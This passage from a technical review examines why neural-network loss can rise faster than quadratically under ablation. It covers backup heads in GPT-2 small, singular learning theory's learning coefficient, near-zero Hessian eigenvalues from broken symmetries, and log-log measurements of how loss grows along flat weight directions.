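| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone lowers the logit difference by 11% or 12%, and removing both lowers it by 51%. In the formula a + b − ab, the corresponding drops are 0%, 0% and 100%. The logit difference is linear in the model's output scores, so the amount by which the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops reflects a real interaction between the heads. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint drop was close to the sum.

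Two further experiments support this reading. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, so the backups' response makes up for part of the loss. Most of this response is not a side effect of layer normalisation, which rescales the remaining activations when an ablation shrinks their total. With the scale held at its original value, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much.

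The data fit the redundancy example less well in one important way. A direction is exactly degenerate only if its first-order effect on the output is zero. Gong and colleagues tested partial ablations by multiplying the name movers' outputs by 1 − t. This has the same effect as shrinking their output weights, so it is a straight step in weight space.

| Fraction t removed from the name movers | Logit difference |
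|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 |
| 1 | 2.357 |

The first quarter of the ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.081, and the last quarter by only 0.041. The effect is largest at the start, where a degenerate direction would have none, so the behavioural loss has a quadratic term along this line, but it is small compared with the damage from removing both groups. As a rough guide, the squared drop is 1.30² = 1.69 for all eleven heads, compared with 0.67² = 0.45 if their separate effects added up. A quadratic prediction built from the separate effects would be too low by a factor of almost four, while in the exact example that prediction is zero.

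The partial ablations affected only the name movers. In the redundancy example, the fourth-power growth appears only when both components shrink together, so this experiment does not determine the order along the joint direction.

### Whether backups are dormant

In the formula a + b − ab, the second component contributes b(1 − a), which is zero while the first is intact. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, by contrast, contribute even while the name movers are intact. Gong and colleagues measured how much each head adds directly to the logit difference, and found that the eight backups together contributed 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

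The other 133 heads compensated for just as much of the loss. Their combined contribution rose from −0.77 to 0.39, so their net effect in the intact model was against the correct answer. Much of the compensation therefore came from a reduction in this negative effect, not from backup heads becoming active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation generally works this way. They studied four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the difference between true and false answers. They gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of later parts of the network to the verdict.

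Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of the later parts changed almost linearly with the signal. If these parts switched on at a threshold, their contributions would stay level and then jump. Of the 81 parts tested downstream of the key neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these the contribution rose as the signal weakened. This agrees with the formula, because b(1 − a) is also linear in a and rises as a falls.

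The formula gives a value of zero in the intact model, but several of these parts opposed the correct answer there. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 at first and reached +3.9 as Ahmad and colleagues removed and then reversed the signal. Removing such a neuron from the intact model is enough to change the output, so its quadratic term is unlikely to be zero. The 52 parts may not be typical of the network, because Ahmad and colleagues chose what to test by looking for weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

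The label "backup" also covers heads that behave differently. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested the four backups that *Interpretability in the Wild* found most similar to name movers. For three of them, removing the name movers changed the effect of an ablation by at most 0.02, so these heads add to the name movers' work but do not replace it. Another backup fits the redundancy pattern much better, since its ablation effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. A backup in the model's last layer went from harming performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24.

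These figures are not directly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different prompt instead of with zero. They also prove that the interaction between a component and the paths around it depends on the second derivative of the output, averaged over the region that the replacements span. If the output is linear over that region, there is no interaction. The same kind of derivative produces quartic growth in the behavioural loss, but only where the first-order effect is also zero.

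### Interactions beyond the name movers

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searched for redundancy more broadly by classifying the connections between parts of GPT-2 small. It calls a group of connections an OR gate if any one of them is enough to keep the receiving part working. Removing one connection from an OR gate barely changed the output, and these gates almost always joined heads with the same function. Gradient-based methods for estimating effects missed these connections, as they would if the first-order effect were close to zero. The test is partly circular, though, because the paper assigned a connection to an OR gate if a search based on removing connections missed it and a search based on restoring them found it. A small effect from a single removal was therefore to be expected.

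*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) provides weaker evidence. In four-layer transformers that sort numbers, removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The joint drop is 14 times the average single drop, not 14 times the sum of the single drops. Accuracy also counts a sequence as wrong if a single number is out of place, so even additive damage to the outputs could make it fall suddenly. Ye selected these components for their large gradients, which makes them poor candidates for directions where the low-order terms vanish.

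Many components interact in the opposite way, so that removing them together raises the loss by less than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. This happens when each component works only when the other is present. In the loss (ab − 1)², for example, setting either weight to zero raises the loss as much as setting both to zero.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports signs of both patterns for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced this ability by between 3.6% and 63.7%, depending on the model. The reduction was below 5% in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which suggests that other heads compensated. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the rest of their group was well over the effect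 of removing the whole group at once.

This pattern also appears in the name-copying task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were already ablated.

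## Exactly zero curvature and merely small curvature

The quadratic term is exactly zero in the redundancy formula a + b − ab, but only small for GPT-2's name movers. The difference matters for singular learning theory, which defines the learning coefficient λ in the limit where the loss threshold ε goes to zero. In that limit, a tiny curvature contributes as much to λ as a large one. Whether exact singularities explain the flatness of real networks therefore depends on how small the loss has to be before the limit applies.

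### The learning coefficient at a finite loss

Bushnaq and colleagues define a version of the coefficient that leaves out the limit:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

V(ε) is again the volume of weights with loss below ε. If V is proportional to ε^p, this formula gives p, so λ(ε) is the exponent with which the volume grows at loss ε. Bushnaq and colleagues compute λ(ε) for the behavioural loss and call twice its value the effective parameter count. A weight with loss w² counts as one parameter, and a weight with loss w⁴ counts as half of one.

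They apply the definition to the loss c²w² + w⁴, whose two terms are equal at w = c. The loss there is 2c⁴, so the behaviour changes when ε is around c⁴. Well above c⁴, the quartic term sets the width of the low-loss interval, which is about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about 1/4. Well below c⁴, the width is about 2ε^(1/2)/c and λ(ε) is about 1/2. If w is the edge of the interval, the exact value is

λ(ε) = (c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²)

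which is 1/3 at w = c.

The paper prints the crossover as ε = c^(1/4), but it should be ε = c⁴. For c = 0.1, c^(1/4) is 0.56 and c⁴ is 0.0001. At ε = 0.01, between these two values, the exact formula gives 0.26, so the quartic term still dominates.

In the limit, this weight is not singular, because its curvature is positive and its learning coefficient is 1/2. But an ablation that moves it by 1 raises the loss by about 1, which is 10,000 times c⁴, and at that scale the loss is approximately quartic in the weight. Proving that a network has no exact singularities would therefore not make the quadratic prediction reliable.

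A low λ(ε) does not prove quartic growth either. Suppose the loss is c²w², with c = 0.1 and w restricted to the range from −1 to 1. The loss never exceeds 0.01, so for any larger ε the whole range has low loss, the volume stops growing, and λ(ε) is 0. At that scale the weight appears not to affect the loss, even though the quadratic prediction is exact.

Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how to set ε. They suggest choosing it to suit the question being studied, for instance by using the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starts.

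### A network that learns to output zero

Murfet and colleagues call λ the correct way to count a deep network's effective parameters. Dmitry Vaintrob disputes this for networks of realistic size in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. Vaintrob accepts that the volume of low-loss weights matters for generalisation and that the sampling estimate of λ measures that volume, but questions whether the estimate reflects the geometry of a singularity.

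The test case is one that should suit the theory. A network with 128 hidden units and no biases computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

on normally distributed inputs, and its target is 0 for every x. When all 256 weights are zero, the network fits the target exactly, the whole Hessian is zero, and the solution is a true singularity.

Vaintrob writes the output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial, or mode, for each degree k. They are scaled so that the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. Only odd degrees appear because tanh is an odd function. The coefficients shrink as the degree rises, at a rate set by the distance from the real line to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh diverges. That distance is π/2, so the squared coefficient of degree k falls roughly as e^(−π√k), from about 0.04 at degree 1 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at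 degree 99.

Weights that fit n examples well can still have an excess loss of about 1/n, so a mode constrains them only if its squared coefficient is above about 1/n. Each constraining mode adds at most 1/2 to the estimate of λ. With a million examples, about ten modes exceed this threshold, so the estimate should be at most about 5.

The post gives a limiting value of 64. If all 128 outgoing weights are zero, the output is zero whatever the other 128 weights are, so 128 directions are constrained and the coefficient is half of 128. An estimate of 64 requires 128 modes, the last of degree 255, which takes about 6 × 10²¹ examples by the rough formula above. Vaintrob concludes that the singular limit applies only to astronomically large datasets. In a sampling experiment, the estimate grew roughly as the square of log n, as expected from the mode count, though Vaintrob warns that this kind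 of sampling is notoriously finicky.

Small curvature has the same effect in a network with no singularity at all. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, analyses the same kind of network with its incoming weights fixed at random values, so that training changes only the outgoing weights. The output is then linear in the trained weights, and every direction has positive curvature. The main term in the generalisation error has one contribution for each curvature ν, proportional to

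nν / (nν + 1)

A direction counts as nearly one parameter when nν is large and nearly zero when nν is small. With a million examples, a direction with ν = 10⁻¹² counts as about a millionth of a parameter. A network can therefore appear to have very few parameters even if its loss is exactly quadratic in every direction.

### The corrected coefficient

In the comments on the post, Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student working on singular learning theory, pointed out that the limiting coefficient is much lower than 64. Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction, and Vaintrob accepted it. For one input, one output and H hidden units, Watanabe gives the exact value as

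λ = (H + r² + r) / (4r + 2)

where r is the square root of H, rounded down. For H = 128, r is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65. For large H the coefficient is close to half the square root of H.

The reason is that the weights have a cheaper way to keep the output near zero than shrinking every outgoing weight. Expanding tanh in powers of x, the coefficient of xᵏ in the output is proportional to

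a₁b₁ᵏ + … + a_H b_Hᵏ

for each odd k. If all the incoming weights b have size t, this sum shrinks as tᵏ. Moderately small incoming weights therefore make the high powers negligible, and the outgoing weights have to satisfy only the first few conditions.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* restates this trade-off as a budget problem. The budget is H, the number of incoming weights. The conditions use 1, 3, 5 and so on units of the budget, and 2λ is the number of conditions it covers, counting fractions and starting with the smallest. When H is 128, the first eleven conditions use 121 units, and the remaining 7 cover 7/23 of the twelfth. The total is 11.30 conditions, so λ is 5.65. For GELU, the conditions use 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on units, and the same rule gives an upper bound of about 5.9. The value 64 is correct only for the network with fixed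 incoming weights.

The correction makes a large difference for this network, although Vaintrob replied that it does not change the fundamental issue. An estimate of 5.65 needs only twelve modes, up to degree 23, which by the same rough formula start to matter at about 3.5 million examples. The mode count ignores constant factors and gives only a minimum, so reaching the limit may still take much more data, but the argument no longer implies that the limit is out of reach. The argument is stronger for wider networks. At H = 10,000, the coefficient is 50, which needs 100 modes and about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples.

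Gerraty's further objection is that this depends on λ growing with width, which it does not do in every network. If tanh is replaced by a linear function, the loss is proportional to

(a₁b₁ + … + a_H b_H)²

and λ is 1/2 at every width. For similar results with a softmax output, and with ReLU units in some cases, Gerraty cites Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, some of which the post had already listed as an exception, and added that activation functions with few terms in their Taylor series behave in a similar way. In the shopping problem, missing terms mean that the cheap items run out sooner.

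Watanabe draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics, that singularities remain essential in wide networks. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the leading term of the generalisation error is about 500,000/n if only the outgoing weights are trained, and at most about 13,737/n if both layers are. But these are limits for a fixed network as n grows, and Watanabe does not say how large n must be before they apply, so they don't answer Vaintrob's objection.

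Vaintrob suggests that singularities still matter in small parts of a network, such as the few frequencies that a network trained on modular addition uses, and at fairly coarse values of ε. Vaintrob also predicts that the gap between the singular limit and realistic data widens in deeper networks with messier data, but offers no experiment to test this.

### Small eigenvalues from broken symmetries

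Researchers noticed that many curvatures were near zero well before they could explain why. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians for small classifiers before and after training. Most of the eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were much larger. On a task with two clusters of points, networks with 18 to 434 weights all had two large eigenvalues, and adding weights only added eigenvalues near zero. The large eigenvalues grew when the clusters overlapped more, so they depended on the data, while the number of eigenvalues near zero depended on the network.

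A histogram of Hessian eigenvalues cannot distinguish an eigenvalue of exactly zero from one of 10⁻⁶, and neither value determines the loss far away. The histograms from Sagun and colleagues therefore do not establish that the Hessian is "very singular," as they called it, or that such degeneracy makes the landscape flat over long distances, as they suggested it might. They did find that the loss was flat along straight lines between two networks trained from the same starting point, but training had selected both endpoints.

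In July 2026 Marcel Kühn and Bernd Rosenow proposed that most of these eigenvalues come from symmetries that the network's nonlinearity slightly breaks. Their paper, *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, starts from a linear network, where the symmetries are exact, and introduces the nonlinearity gradually. The activation function multiplies negative inputs by 1 − s, so it is linear at s = 0 and a ReLU at s = 1. It can also be written as

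(1 − s/2)z + (s/2)|z|

Along a symmetry direction δ of the linear network, the first part contributes nothing to the output change Jδ, and the rest is proportional to s. Curvature is an average of ‖Jδ‖², so it grows as s².

Kühn and Rosenow tested this on a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, whose 460-dimensional weight space has 400 symmetry directions when s = 0. Almost all the eigenvalues that began at zero grew in proportion to s², up to the full ReLU. The 20 that correspond to rescaling a hidden unit stayed at exactly zero.

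They then examined their trained image classifier, which has 410,880 weights. To find which directions the symmetries would make flat, they removed the ReLUs from a copy of the network. They also rescaled the inputs to separate the effect of symmetry from that of input directions with little variation. In the copy, 409,980 directions were flat or nearly flat and 900 were curved.

A random direction lies 99.8% inside a flat set that large, so finding the directions with small eigenvalues there proves little. The large eigenvalues are more informative, because apart from nine outliers, the 900 most curved directions of the real network lay almost entirely outside the flat set. The 5,000 most curved directions covered 95% of the 900 that the linear copy predicted, which leaves little of that curvature for the other 400,000 or so.

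This is good evidence that broken symmetries account for most of the small eigenvalues in this network, which had only two hidden layers and classified 53% of test images correctly. Kühn and Rosenow expect this explanation to extend to the fully connected blocks of transformers but did not test one. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), attributes much of the redundancy in modern networks to exact symmetries, but in the image classifier, broken symmetries outnumber exact ones by about 1,500 to 1.

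Broken symmetries can also produce losses like c²w² + w⁴. Along most of a linear network's symmetry directions, the loss grows as t⁴ for a step of size t. A slight nonlinearity of strength s adds a term proportional to s²t², so the crossover between the two terms occurs at a step size proportional to s. There may also be a mixed cubic term, and s is 1 in a real ReLU network, so the crossover need not be small. Kühn and Rosenow measured curvature at the trained weights, not the loss after a long step, so their experiments do not show where the crossover occurs.

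### Saturation

Curvature can also be low because of saturation, where every derivative of the loss is small. Suppose a classifier assigns a score z to the correct one of two answers, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 10, the loss, its slope and its curvature are all about 0.000045 in size. An ablation that cuts z to 0 raises the loss by 0.693, but the gradient and quadratic terms together give a predicted rise of about 0.0027.

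Adding the third- and fourth-order terms brings the estimate only to 0.029, whereas for a quartic loss they would correct it. Near z = 10 the loss grows almost exponentially as z falls, by a factor of about e for each unit, so no single power describes the growth. The measured exponent would rise from about 1.6 after a cut of 1 to about 4.1 after a cut of 4, and measurements taken only around a cut of 4 would suggest quartic growth.

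Replacing the training loss with a behavioural loss removes the slope but may not remove the saturation. If the behavioural loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, the quadratic prediction for the same ablation is 0.0023, while the actual value is again about 0.693. If the loss is the squared change in z, the predicted and actual values are both 100. When a direction is flat in probabilities but curved in scores, the output function caused the flatness, and the direction's weights may not be degenerate.

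### ReLU thresholds

Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives 1 from the data and −2 from its bias, so it outputs ReLU(−1) = 0. If an ablation removes a fraction t of the bias, the output is ReLU(2t − 1). The behavioural loss is zero up to t = 0.5 and (2t − 1)² after that, reaching 1 at t = 1, when the bias is fully removed.

Every derivative at the intact weights is zero, so no Taylor expansion around them can predict the rise in loss. By the usual definition the order of vanishing is infinite, as in a free direction, but here the loss stays flat only up to the threshold. A GELU unit in the same position would be saturated, with a small slope where the ReLU's slope is zero.

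Each input in a dataset may have its own threshold. Suppose an input with threshold τ has loss (t − τ)² once t exceeds τ. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is t³/3. If their density is instead proportional to τ, the average is t⁴/6. The average loss can therefore grow as the fourth power of t even when no single input has a quartic loss.

The table below gives the loss increase from partial ablations as a percentage of the increase from the full ablation. The second column is for t⁴, the third is for 0.01t² + t⁴, and the last two are for the saturated classifier and the single ReLU unit.

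| Fraction t removed | Exactly quartic | Small curvature plus quartic | Saturation | ReLU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 31.6% | 31.9% | 11.4% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At these distances, measurement noise could easily hide the difference between the first two losses, and all four rise mostly in the last quarter of the ablation. They are easier to tell apart with much smaller steps. Halving a step of t = 0.01 divides the increase by 16 for the quartic loss, by about 4 for the loss with small curvature, and by about 2 for the saturated one, while the ReLU unit shows no increase at either step size. However, the quartic increase at t = 0.01 is only 10⁻⁸, which is too small to measure in single precision when the loss is near 1.

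## Measurements along flat directions in trained networks

The simplest way to measure an order of vanishing is to move the weights in steps along a chosen direction and record the change in loss at each distance t. If the change is ctᵖ, its logarithm is log c + p log t, so the measurements lie on a straight line with slope p on log-log axes. Two points are enough to estimate the slope.

The behavioural loss suits this test better than the training loss. Away from a minimum, the training loss has a gradient term, which dominates at short distances and gives a slope of 1. Averaging the changes at t and −t cancels this term.

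### What bends the line

On a real plot the line is straight over a limited range, if at all. At short distances, rounding hides the change in loss, because single precision stores about seven significant digits and so loses changes below about 10⁻⁷ when the loss is near 1. An increase of t⁴ reaches that size at t = 0.018, and an increase of t⁶ at t = 0.07. The behavioural loss again has an advantage, because it subtracts the two sets of outputs before squaring. In the quartic case the outputs change by t², which can be detected down to about t = 0.0003.

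A small error in the direction matters most at short distances. In the loss 100x² + y⁴, the y-axis is the flat direction. A direction 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) away from it has a loss of about 0.01t² + t⁴ at a distance t. On a log-log plot, the slope is close to 2 well below t = 0.1 and close to 4 only well above it. A perfectly chosen direction with a small curvature of its own can produce the same curve, so the plot can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

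At long distances the loss levels off and the slope falls towards zero. The table below combines all three effects, using a loss that saturates as g/(1 + g), where g = 0.01t² + t⁴, plus a constant error of 10⁻⁷.

| Distance t | Slope at that distance |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 |

The slope never exceeds 3.8, although the loss has a quartic term with a coefficient of 1. At t = 1 the slope is 2, the same as for an ordinary quadratic loss. A single slope fitted to the whole range would therefore mean little. A stretch of constant slope is more useful evidence, but even a constant slope of 4 could come from a curved set of minima.

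### Measuring the Fisher matrix along the line

Shirodkar tracks the Fisher matrix F instead of the loss, recomputing the directional Fisher, uᵀFu, at each displaced point θ + tu, where u has length 1. This measures how strongly the outputs respond to a further small step along u. If the loss has order 2k, the directional Fisher grows as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. Shirodkar gives a machine-checked proof of this result.

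If the outputs change by tᵏg, where g depends on the input, their rate of change with t is ktᵏ⁻¹g, and the average square of this rate is k²t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾⟨‖g‖²⟩. The slope of this average against t on logarithmic axes is therefore 0 for an ordinary direction, 2 for quartic growth and 4 for order 6. Adding 2 to the slope gives the order of vanishing.

Away from the original weights, the directional Fisher differs from the second derivative of the loss. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence is t⁴, its second derivative is 12t², but the directional Fisher is 8t². The other 4t² is the residual part of the Hessian, which grows as the outputs move away from their original values. The directional Fisher and the second derivative have the same exponent, so either could be used to find the order.

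High orders are easier to measure with the directional Fisher, whose exponent in t is 2 lower than the divergence's. At t = 0.01, a divergence of t⁶ is 10⁻¹², while the corresponding directional Fisher is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The gradients have to be computed from outputs sampled from the model, as in the definition of the Fisher matrix. Using the real targets instead can give a straight line with the wrong slope. For example, a model with output w² and target 0 has a squared error of w⁴, so k is 2 and the directional Fisher has slope 2. The gradient of the squared error is 4w³, and its square has slope 6, which would imply k = 4. Shirodkar warns about this kind of error and concludes that a good fit does not guarantee that the exponent is correct.

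### Choosing a direction to measure

The method requires a direction as input. Shirodkar argues that choosing the eigenvector of the Fisher matrix with the smallest eigenvalue usually finds a symmetry, which is a direction that reparametrises the network without changing its function. A network with L layers of width d has about (L − 1)d² such directions. For five layers of width 6, that is 144, and only a few other directions may have a finite order above 2.

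The few flat directions along which the loss rises at a finite higher order are hard to distinguish from symmetries, along which it stays constant. If the network is exactly at a singular point, all the flat directions have Hessian eigenvalue zero, and an eigenvalue solver returns arbitrary mixtures of them. If the network is slightly off that point, the eigenvalue of a finite-order direction rises above zero while those of the symmetries stay at zero, so the lowest eigenvalues belong to the symmetries. Using fewer inputs than the layer's width adds more zero eigenvalues, in directions that the sample doesn't test.

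Shirodkar therefore constructs the direction from the two K-FAC matrices of each layer. One gives the direction in which the activations have almost no component, and the other gives the direction that barely affects the output. The method takes whichever stands out more. It then combines the results from different layers into one step, because a dead hidden unit has no effect until both its incoming and outgoing weights grow.

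The method then computes the directional Fisher at 16 distances between 0.01 and 0.5. It selects the range of distances where a power law fits best, without using the expected order, and requires an r² (the share of the variation that the fit explains) above 0.95.

Skipping the shortest distances reduces the effect of a slightly wrong direction. Shirodkar's formula for how far to skip underestimates the unwanted component of such a direction. It assumes a component of size ε when the cosine with the correct direction is 1 − ε, but the size is about √(2ε). At a cosine of 0.99, that is 0.14 rather than 0.01. The selection doesn't use the formula, so this error does not affect the measured orders.

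### Measured orders

The table compares Shirodkar's measurements with the values of k that the activation function or the depth predicts.

| Network and direction | Predicted k | Measured k |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer block with GELU, constructed direction | 2 | 1.95 |
| The same block, along a coordinate axis | 2 | 1.26 |
| Transformer with squared ReLU | 3 | 2.99 |
| Vision transformer with GELU | 2 | 2.02 to 2.03 |
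| Vision transformer with squared ReLU | 3 | 3.00 |
| Linear network with 3 layers | 3 | 3.00 |
| Linear network with 4 layers | 4 | 4.02 |
| Linear network with 5 layers | 5 | 5.07 |

In the GELU block, the measured order depends strongly on the choice of direction. Along the coordinate axis, the fitted k of 1.26 would mean an order of about 2.5, which is impossible at a minimum of a smooth loss. This axis mixes the degenerate direction with curved ones, so the fitted slope falls between the slopes for those directions. The constructed direction gives an order of 3.9, close to the predicted 4.

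The five-layer linear network is a useful check because its predicted order is 10, while none of the activation functions tested gives an order above 8. A method that merely detected dead units and reported a typical value for them could not have produced this result.

The vision transformers are the best evidence that such directions arise during training. Shirodkar trained these six-block models with weight decay on 100 classes of ImageNet, and some of their hidden capacity became inactive without anyone setting it to zero. The inactive directions were mixtures of several units, so a scan along individual units would have missed them. The measured orders were averages over three random starts.

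Shirodkar also studied a purpose-built network in which two hidden units had identical weights. Moving their incoming weights apart by equal and opposite amounts cancels the first-order change in the output and leaves a second-order one. The measured k was 2 for both GELU and squared ReLU, because this second-order change depends on the curvature of the activation function where the units operate. Moving the outgoing weights apart left the output unchanged.

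In a squared-ReLU transformer learning modular addition, the number of dead directions in one block rose from 188 to 562 during training, while the measured order k stayed between 2.96 and 3.05. The order therefore appears to be a property of the architecture.

### How far these measurements reach

These measurements are part of one author's research programme, and Shirodkar's papers, two of them written with P. J. Narayanan, also supply the theory, the methods for finding directions and one of the optimisers. Several of the cleanest results come from constructed cases, where Shirodkar set a unit's weights to zero by hand and recovered the known order. The linear networks are only partly natural, because Shirodkar trained them on a target that needs fewer dimensions than they have, until one dimension vanished to machine precision.

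Ordinary training often produced nothing to measure. In a transformer trained with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each weight update across directions, none of the 24 directions tested in one block gave a settled slope. In a small network with noisy targets, AdamW left no dead units because the spare units fitted the noise. A fine-tuned DINOv2 model also had no dead units, and its flat directions were symmetries. Its weakest hidden units still had 44% to 73% of the median weight norm in their blocks.

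Shirodkar says that standard language-model pretraining stays in a phase where this kind of singularity does not form, but *Measuring Dead Directions* does not test any model trained on text. The paper also describes its modular-addition transformers inconsistently, giving them a width of 8 in one place and a depth of 8 in another. The width cannot be 8, because the paper reports over 600 dead directions in one block.

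The classification depends partly on having a predicted value of k. A direction counts as a singularity if the slope is steady, the directional Fisher is large enough, and k matches the prediction. A lower k counts as contamination, and a higher k as a crossing of several sets of minima. For a direction of unknown type, a non-integer k would still indicate a problem, but a wrong integer might go unnoticed.

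The main limitation for ablation is that the measurements track how the loss rises as a dead unit grows back, whereas removing a dead unit doesn't change the loss. They establish that orders of 4, 6 and higher exist in some trained networks and that the predictions about them hold, but they don't show that the loss follows such a curve when any working component is removed.

### Random noise in language models

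Most weight-space experiments on language models use random directions, unlike the edit by Merullo and colleagues, which targets low curvature. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to every weight and tested the resulting models on benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 until the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.0015. The coding score fell slowly from 0.88 to 0.74 at a standard deviation of 0.004, then to 0.45 at 0.005 and to 0 at 0.006.

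Chen and colleagues call the flat region along random directions a basin, and found that larger models in the same family have wider basins. When they instead searched for the most damaging direction, scores on every benchmark collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

Benchmark performance that stays flat and then collapses could come from a high-order loss or from the way the benchmark is scored. A benchmark counts each answer as right or wrong. If noise shifts the model's answer scores in proportion to the noise's size, a correct answer stays correct until the shift exceeds its lead over the alternatives, even though the squared change in the scores grows quadratically from the start. Chen and colleagues found a smooth landscape when they measured likelihood instead of benchmark success, which weakens the case for a high-order loss.

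They argue that the basin reflects more than this threshold. At a noise level of 0.01, nine altered copies of Qwen2.5-7B all refused a request for help with hacking, but worded their refusals differently. This suggests the basin preserves meaning but not exact words. The different wording also means that the outputs were already changing inside the basin, so the behavioural loss was not zero there.

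Their results for a smaller model, with 127 million weights, include enough numbers to calculate slopes. The loss without noise was 3.05.

| Noise per weight | Rise in loss | Slope from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | – |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 3.4 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 4.1 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 3.6 |
| 0.035 | 4.36 | 2.4 |

The slope starts near 2, rises to about 4 and falls again as the loss begins to level off. The published losses have only two decimals, so the first slope could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.0, but the later slopes are more reliable.

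The order of vanishing describes the loss at the shortest distances, where the slope is lowest, so a slope of 4 at a noise level of 0.025 is not evidence that the order is 4. But the quadratic prediction fails at larger distances. A quadratic fitted to the rise of 0.08 at 0.01 predicts rises of 0.5 at 0.025 and 0.72 at 0.030, and the actual rises are about three and four times as large. In Su's experiments on GPT-2, the loss also rose faster than quadratically, but the departure was smaller, with an exponent of about 2.2.

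Training can change where this departure begins. Chen and colleagues trained the same architecture with noise of 0.01 added to the weights at each step. Adding noise of 0.035 to the trained weights then raised the loss by 0.41, compared with 4.36 without this training, while the loss before adding that noise was only 0.06 higher. A crossover size measured in one model may therefore not apply to another with the same architecture.

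### The distance to a fixed change in behaviour

One way to measure flatness along a direction is to find how far the weights can move before the loss reaches a fixed cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* to estimate how much of weight space behaves like a given network. They chose random directions and searched along each for the distance r at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original outputs reached a cutoff ε, set by default to 0.01 nats.

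In a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ. If the divergence grows as rᵖ, then r is proportional to ε^(1/p) and the volume to ε^(N/p). A plot of volume against ε on logarithmic axes would then have slope N/2 for quadratic growth and N/4 for quartic growth. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose found a slope consistent with N/2. An image classifier with 3.4 million weights gave a similar result for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. At 10⁻⁶ nats, rounding errors stopped the search from converging.

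So the divergence along these random directions grows quadratically, but this says little about the flat ones. Consider a loss with one quadratic and 999 quartic coordinates:

x₁² + x₂⁴ + … + x₁₀₀₀⁴

A random direction has an average squared component of 1/1000 along each coordinate. After a step of length r, the quadratic coordinate adds about 0.001r² to the loss and the quartic ones together add about 0.003r⁴. The quadratic term is larger until r is about 0.6. At shorter distances, the loss in the test would appear to grow quadratically, although 99.9% of the coordinates are quartic.

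Scherlis and Belrose point out that sampling estimates of λ are usually well below N/2, the slope they measured. They suggest that the difference comes from using the divergence instead of the training loss, or from weighting the volume by a bell curve. In the same example, λ is 250.25, but an estimate from random directions at short distances would give 500. Missing the rare, long directions could therefore also contribute to the gap.

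Scherlis and Belrose knew that random sampling misses the longest directions and underestimates the volume, so they sampled flatter directions more often. If the loss were quadratic, choosing directions with the inverse square root of the full Hessian would give the exact volume every time. On a network with 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits, this method hardly improved on plain random sampling. Using only the Hessian's diagonal, which ignores most of the curvature, worked much better.

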